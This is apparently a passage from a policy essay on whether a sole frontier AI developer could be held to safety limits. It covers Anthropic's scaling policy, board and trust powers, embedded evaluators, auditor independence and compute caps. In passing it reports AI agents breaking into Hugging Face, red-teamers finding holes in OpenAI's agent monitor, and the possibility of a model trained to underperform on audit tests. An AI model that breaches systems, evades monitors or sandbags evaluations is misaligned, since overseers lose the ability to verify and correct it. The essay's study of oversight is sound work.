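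Another reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the results came in. Some of the stricter safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that its highest security standard was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

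Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise it had let people believe in. Some recalled employees saying the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. One critic had repeatedly predicted that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. Williams and Freund accept that many people took the commitment to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also think dropping the commitment makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, because admitting high risk in a report would cause far less alarm than breaking a commitment to pause.

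They nevertheless came to agree with the change after a "rather negative" first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. The old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since an admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. I find this defence of the new policy fairly convincing, but it counts heavily against the old one, because informed outsiders did not find the promise credible even while it was in force.

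Anthropic's main argument was about competitors, and a sole developer could not use it. It could still use the others, since tests can be ambiguous even without competitors. The episode also fits the open repeal in the earlier illustration, because Anthropic kept the promise while the safeguards were manageable, then publicly withdrew it before the more demanding ones were required.

### A promise that applies only in the lead

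Anthropic has retained one promise to delay, which is closer than any other published commitment to what a sole developer would have to pledge. This lead condition is in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December. It applies if Anthropic has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

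| Term | Who decides | With no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A "highly capable" model exists or is imminent | Anthropic, using a threshold it can revise | Still a matter of judgement |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Anthropic | Met, unless the developer suspects a hidden project |
| A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Same people, with no rival's safety case for comparison |
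| Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic | Should not arise |
| Changes to the clause | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Same |

The clause's duty begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, but a change in Anthropic's beliefs is enough to end it. In a close race, the duty might never begin.

The same words would bind a developer much more strongly if it had no rivals. It could not honestly claim to have lost its lead, so its duty to delay would last until it had a strong safety argument. The clause covers both development and release. But it would not set a fixed limit on capability, because a developer that convinced itself the risk was contained could go as far as it liked.

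A lot therefore depends on the words "highly capable", which refer to a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. The threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if AI progress was, or Anthropic expected it to become, twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In July Anthropic added to the second alternative that progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. The trend must now also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

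The July change can greatly raise the growth needed to meet this part of the test. Anthropic measures progress by combining growth in compute with gains in efficiency. Suppose that without AI's help this measure would now grow fourfold a year, and that its fastest growth over an extended period was ninefold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so the April version would require 16-fold growth in a year (4 × 4) and the July version 81-fold (9 × 9). A developer with 30-fold annual growth would therefore meet this part of the test under the April version but not under the July version.

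Anthropic's change made it harder to reach a threshold that constrains Anthropic itself. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to mark the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster and faster. If AI's help only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress would probably continue at the same rate.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then told US securities regulators, on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. The outside evaluator METR had already found it plausible that models from July had met the threshold. In an earlier filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

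That determination meets or nearly meets the first half of the lead condition, depending on what "imminently" means. The second half is harder to satisfy while several companies are near the frontier. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### A delay that no clause required

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. Anthropic may have done both, but only a delay in training limits what a developer can use internally. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*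 (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

This is good evidence that a developer with rivals will sometimes give something up for safety, but weaker evidence about commitment, since the people who chose the delay could also end it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders have no way to enforce this, because it depends on what the company believes.

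### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake some power over the company. The trustees choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. They appointed Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 they added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave their appointees a majority.

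The Trust has used its main power, though slowly, and its appointees became a board majority two months after Anthropic dropped the pause. A board majority could dismiss a chief executive who ignored the policy. But, as with Stasavage's veto holders, whether it would depends on what the directors want, and these directors have run large businesses.

The Trust's direct power over the policy is smaller. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees can object to a change but not veto it. Since April 2026 they have been able to order outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

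Anthropic's board and the Trust can veto a decision to go ahead only when the company justifies it largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. Both must then approve the report that makes this argument. A sole developer could not make the argument, because there would be no other frontier models to compare with its own. The veto would therefore never apply, and the two executives would decide by themselves.

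A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the Trust. This is difficult because the required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but if enough investors agreed that restraint was costing them too much, they could lawfully remove the Trust's powers.

### Applying the three tests

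Outsiders would see some breaches of Anthropic's policy. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. At least 200 employees see an unredacted copy. But a breach of the lead condition would mostly be a wrong judgement, such as accepting a weak safety argument, and outsiders would need the private evidence to recognise it.

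Punishment for breaking the policy depends almost entirely on insiders. Staff can report violations, the board can replace executives, and the Trust can replace directors. The policy is voluntary by its own terms and gives outsiders no right to enforce it. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

A published policy is easy to repeal. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the revisions were sensible, and some strengthened oversight, but the same procedure can remove a promise as easily as clarify one. A new version can also take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it, whereas Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year delay before new rules take effect.

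### What entrenchment would add

A developer could make its promise harder to change by requiring an outsider's consent. Anthropic, for instance, could write the lead condition into its certificate of incorporation and forbid any amendment without the Trust's approval. It would also have to remove shareholders' ability to bypass the Trust, or the veto would last only as long as investors tolerated it. The developer might also buy off whoever held the veto, a weakness Schelling saw in his house buyer's bet.

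A waiting period is a milder option. If amendments took effect only after a year, legislators and regulators would have time to respond. The delay would do little to reduce the temptation, since a developer with no rivals can wait.

A right to sue would help punish a breach, but lawsuits are slow. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board sued to stop Unilever from transferring the Israeli business to a local licensee, and a judge declined to block the deal while the case continued. An AI developer could finish a training run during a similar dispute. To be useful, the right would need a clear trigger, such as exceeding a compute cap, and an automatic halt to training while the court decided. The plaintiff should also be someone a breach would harm, perhaps a state that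 had closed its own AI programme in return for the developer's promise.

Legislation can give someone the power to sue a developer and set a penalty. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer expected to earn $1 billion from a new model, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.1 percent of that gain. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, so the law doesn't automatically make its lead condition enforceable.

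The law thus slightly deters a developer from breaking its published policy but does almost nothing to stop it from repealing that policy. If a statute set the capability limit, the developer could not change it on its own. Amodei has proposed something in this direction, with legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legislature could still raise the limit, and if there were only one developer, most of the people qualified to advise on whether that was safe would probably work for that developer.

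## Can outside auditors hold it to a limit?

A written limit restrains a developer only if someone can check whether the developer is keeping to it. Most proposals give that job to outside auditors, and in the second half of 2026 the leading AI companies began letting some into their offices. But auditors' powers differ. They may be able to see a developer's models and records, judge whether it has broken the limit, publish that judgement, or stop the work. A company's accountants usually have only the first three powers, while a restaurant inspector has all four and can close the kitchen.

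An auditor's powers to monitor training runs, halt them and publish findings are each less useful without the others. An auditor can't halt a run without knowing that it has begun, and even an auditor with full access can reassure only the developer if it isn't allowed to publish what it finds.

### What embedded evaluators may do

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a developer as an employee. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose well before OpenAI had a final version to test. Tests before release would also miss a breach of a capability limit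 if the breach happened only during training or internal use.

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

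OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, describes four narrower agreements. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

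| Arrangement | See | Judge | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Own conclusions | Yes, with redactions Anthropic can require | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and approved staff, for four months | Own conclusions on four agreed questions | Two reports, with redactions OpenAI can request | No |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | Own priorities within that run | Yes, subject to redaction and delay | No |
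| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Own conclusions | Released models only, with redactions | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mostly advice to OpenAI | Some findings | No |

The evaluators can reach their own conclusions, but those conclusions have no formal effect. If METR decided that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds, Anthropic would still decide whether its policy applied.

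*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

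In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This is the most serious gap for a capability limit, because a developer that secretly exceeded a limit would do so with that kind of model. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so the committee would know about a breach but the public would not.

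### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR had already studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29, on terms that predate the October announcement, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, it interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff used AI. The scores covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received permission to try those models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

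METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3, and its staff did not all agree.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it confidently ruled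 out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but outsiders still have to trust its judgement.

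Even so, METR found a discrepancy that outsiders without confidential access could not have found. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the confidential version, which METR also read, Anthropic's best estimate was only slightly under double, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated what was happening (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is good evidence that access improves detection. But METR published in November, three months after the risk report, and a developer can build a good deal in that time.

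### Checking the argument for safety

METR's October review was a smaller exercise. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its case rested on a chain of claims, the first being that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions.

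The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

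That reasoning makes a capability limit more important than the modest verdict implies. If the models were safe mainly because they could not do much harm, a developer that pushed capabilities would remove the main reason for thinking them safe, and the weak monitoring would matter a great deal.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

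To its credit, METR criticised the evidence or its presentation in each of its May, October and November reviews, even though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator concluded that the risk was too high and the developer disagreed.

### Procedures and capabilities

An auditor can check many safety procedures against records, such as whether the monitoring system covered every internal model last month. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, so even a simple finding may need a follow-up audit.

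A breach of a capability limit is harder to establish because nobody measures the pace of capability progress well. Suppose an agreement allowed a developer to improve its models at up to 1.5 times their earlier pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, about 2 times, would breach that limit, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3, which would comply. METR had better access than any previous outsider but still could not have shown beyond reasonable doubt whether Anthropic was in breach.

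A limit on the level of capability should be easier to audit than a limit on its growth, because the auditor needs to test only one model and can ignore why it improved. Even then, an auditor can conclude from a failed test that the model is probably below some level, but from a pass only that it is at or above that level. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the problem is growing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or give auditors an earlier version.

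Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people are more enthusiastic about auditing than the science justifies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more than certifying a conclusion, because other researchers need the evidence to develop better standards, and so Anthropic's redactions are a larger loss than they seem.

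Detection does not have to be certain to deter. In the earlier illustration, the developer gained 6 from a breach and faced a penalty of 20, so a secret breach stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection rose above 30 percent (6/20). This assumes that whoever imposes the penalty will act on what the auditor finds. A court that demanded near certainty would dismiss an estimate of 1.3 to 3, so the chance of punishment might stay close to zero even with excellent auditors on site.

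Compute is more promising. METR could confidently rule out compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, though it was unsure about almost everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor how the company allocates compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. But partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion about that division, and it had no way to insist on the check.

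### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Many polluting plants there had to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The regulator suspected the reports were worthless. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

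About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate technical team returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some measurements (a back-check). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true share was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditing firms behaved differently under the two systems, so incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had caused the false reports.

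The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst offenders. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports reduced pollution partly because they went to a regulator that could shut plants down.

A companion experiment supports that interpretation. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists found that more than doubling official inspections led to more citations but hardly any more penalties, and had little effect on pollution. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they already went to the ones they were most likely to punish, so the extra visits mostly turned up smaller violations that the regulator did not pursue.

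The lesson about payment should carry over to AI quite well, since it depends on ordinary self-interest, but the rest of the design may not. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and back-checks. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, many auditors and a pollutant that a second team could measure with a probe.

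Back-checks work better when an auditor takes many readings. If a second team repeats one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At that rate, an auditor who gives one verdict a year on a single developer has a 20 percent chance of having that verdict checked.

### One client

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, and Transluce is not accepting any for its work at OpenAI. This avoids the most obvious fault of the old system in Gujarat, where companies paid their own auditors. But evaluators also need access, which only the developer can grant. METR's September summary about Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) was based partly on ten business days of access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR has since acknowledged that its willingness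 to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

When there are several developers, an evaluator that loses access to one can continue at the others, where its criticism may improve its reputation. If there were only one, an evaluator that lost access would have nothing left to evaluate. Its staff would also be more tempted to favor the developer, because no other frontier developer could hire them. Even with several developers, a member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during the November assessment, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, roughly as an accounting firm would.

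Having many clients doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, and still approved misleading accounts. Losing Enron would have hurt the partners who dealt with it far more than the firm as a whole. If there were only one AI developer, every auditor would depend on it as those partners depended on Enron.

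*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most damaging. An auditor can hire more staff and reduce its conflicts of interest, but it cannot hold a developer to a promise the developer wants to break if the developer can end the arrangement.

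The loss of rivals would also make an auditor's measurements worse. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated its later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR could raise the issue only because it had other companies' results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. An auditor of a sole developer could compare that developer only with its own past, using records the developer kept.

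A company with a legal monopoly could let auditors publish much more. Anthropic justified its redactions by the risk of helping other developers, and a monopolist could not make that argument in the same form. It might still worry about thieves, foreign governments or illegal projects, and a state project could classify the evidence altogether, so whether auditors gained anything would depend on who owned the developer.

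### Making auditors harder to dismiss

Public funding is the simplest reform to copy from Gujarat. A levy on the developer could pay for audits at a rate the developer did not control. However, METR already relies on donations, so money is the smaller part of the problem. Public auditors would also need a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw, and some protection from the government paying them, which might want a more capable system.

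In accounting, auditors are commonly rotated to limit friendships with the companies they audit. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years, and the European Union generally requires a new auditing firm after ten. But each change loses some of what the old auditor had learned, and METR needed eleven weeks to reach a tentative answer about one aspect of one company. Perhaps a dozen organisations could do such work today. Random assignment among so few would give some protection against favouritism, but the developer would soon know them all.

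Several auditors look better, provided they check the same thing. OpenAI has four, but each examines a different part of its work, so none is well placed to contradict another. Two teams could instead measure the same model separately and publish both results, which would come close to a back-check. The developer would have to keep every major version of its models and the training records so that a second team could repeat the first team's measurements a year later. Auditors would also need to hear from staff without the company's approval, a sensitive matter since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

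None of these reforms lets an auditor stop anything. A regulator would need the power to block training, and whether approval must come before training would matter as much as the power itself. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and an investigation takes 120. A developer that may proceed until the regulator objects will finish training before the investigation ends, whereas one that needs approval first can't start until the investigation is over. A sole developer could wait without being overtaken, so the usual complaint about slow approvals would be weaker than it is today.

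Amodei draws a comparison with banks, whose supervisors do have such powers. American examiners have a legal right to inspect banks, and their agencies can order a bank to stop unsafe practices. Yet Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on problems they had identified. A regulator that depended on a sole developer for expertise, or had come to share its outlook, would probably be even slower to act.

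A legislature could help without creating a new regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence missing from METR's public report. This would let more people examine the evidence behind an audit without publishing trade secrets, though Congress would need advisers who understood it.

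### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, an unusual and valuable requirement. They have to describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire an auditor. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required independent audits from 2030.

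New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version passed by legislators in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. Neither state's law gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

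The European Union goes further. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators assess their most advanced models, with some exceptions. They also agree to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, although each company judges that itself. The code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a model, require measures to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

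A developer that wanted European customers would take the Commission's powers over sales seriously. Those powers are much weaker against a developer that trains its strongest model outside Europe and keeps it for internal use, because the Commission would have no product to withdraw.

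## Would a cap on computing power hold?

A developer needs chips to train a model, even one it keeps secret by never releasing it. The chips for a frontier model fill large buildings and draw enough power for outsiders to notice, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons for limiting compute rather than another input: inspectors can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, and both can count it.

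*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies make AI chips. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make those processors. China's chip industry is growing and already produces some notable AI chips.

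Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in large data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

### Counting a training run

A *compute cap* limits the compute that a developer may use to train a model or hold at one site. The standard estimate for training is

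compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three times what a cap of 10²⁴ would allow. DeepSeek could have complied with such a cap by cutting the training text to 4.5 trillion tokens or by using a smaller model.

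DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small fraction of them for each token. Counting every parameter would put its training run at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times the total from counting only the active ones, so a cap has to specify which parameters count.

### The MIRI proposal

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would set these limits on training:

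| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Anyone with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would have to keep the chips at a declared site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them to declared sites, and monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its destination.

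Inspectors could install cameras at the declared sites, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The agreement would also restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduced the compute it needs, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites.

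Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that there was no political will for it. Much of the design deals with mistrust between states, which would matter less if a single government were regulating a company. The training limits and the chip register would still apply, but a cap meant to hold a developer at its present level would probably have to be well above 10²⁴ operations, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed that figure by mid-2025.

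### How a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer held to 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The developer's *effective compute*, the compute it uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency, would have grown ninefold without any breach of the cap.

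The factor of three comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues about models from 2012 to 2023. Two later estimates are close to it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about 3 from the falling prices of open models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5 from the relation between training compute and the length of the tasks models can complete.

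Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks and estimates 6, or 9 by another method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds between 16 and 60 in recent data and estimates about 20 after allowing for older evidence.

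| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 9× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 12× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 36× |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 100× (4× to 2,500×) |
| MIRI | 20× (range 2× to 200×) | 400× (4× to 40,000×) |

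Three therefore looks like a cautious figure, although the ranges are too wide to rely on any one number. MIRI's estimate also measures something slightly different, namely how fast developers reduce the computing power needed to match an earlier model, which may be easier than surpassing it. That rate matters most for a secret project trying to catch up with a sole developer, while the pace at the frontier matters more for the developer itself.

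A cap on computing power could fail to limit capabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, 2025), so a cap set at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed GPT-5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while the best models have improved as if it had grown more than 30-fold. If a cap stopped only the growth in compute, and everything else continued, models would still improve each year as if compute had grown nearly sevenfold (30/4.5).

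### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Other progress might not continue under a cap. These estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, and some improvements only make a difference in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. According to the paper, two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. A developer that couldn't increase its compute would get much less from discoveries of this kind.

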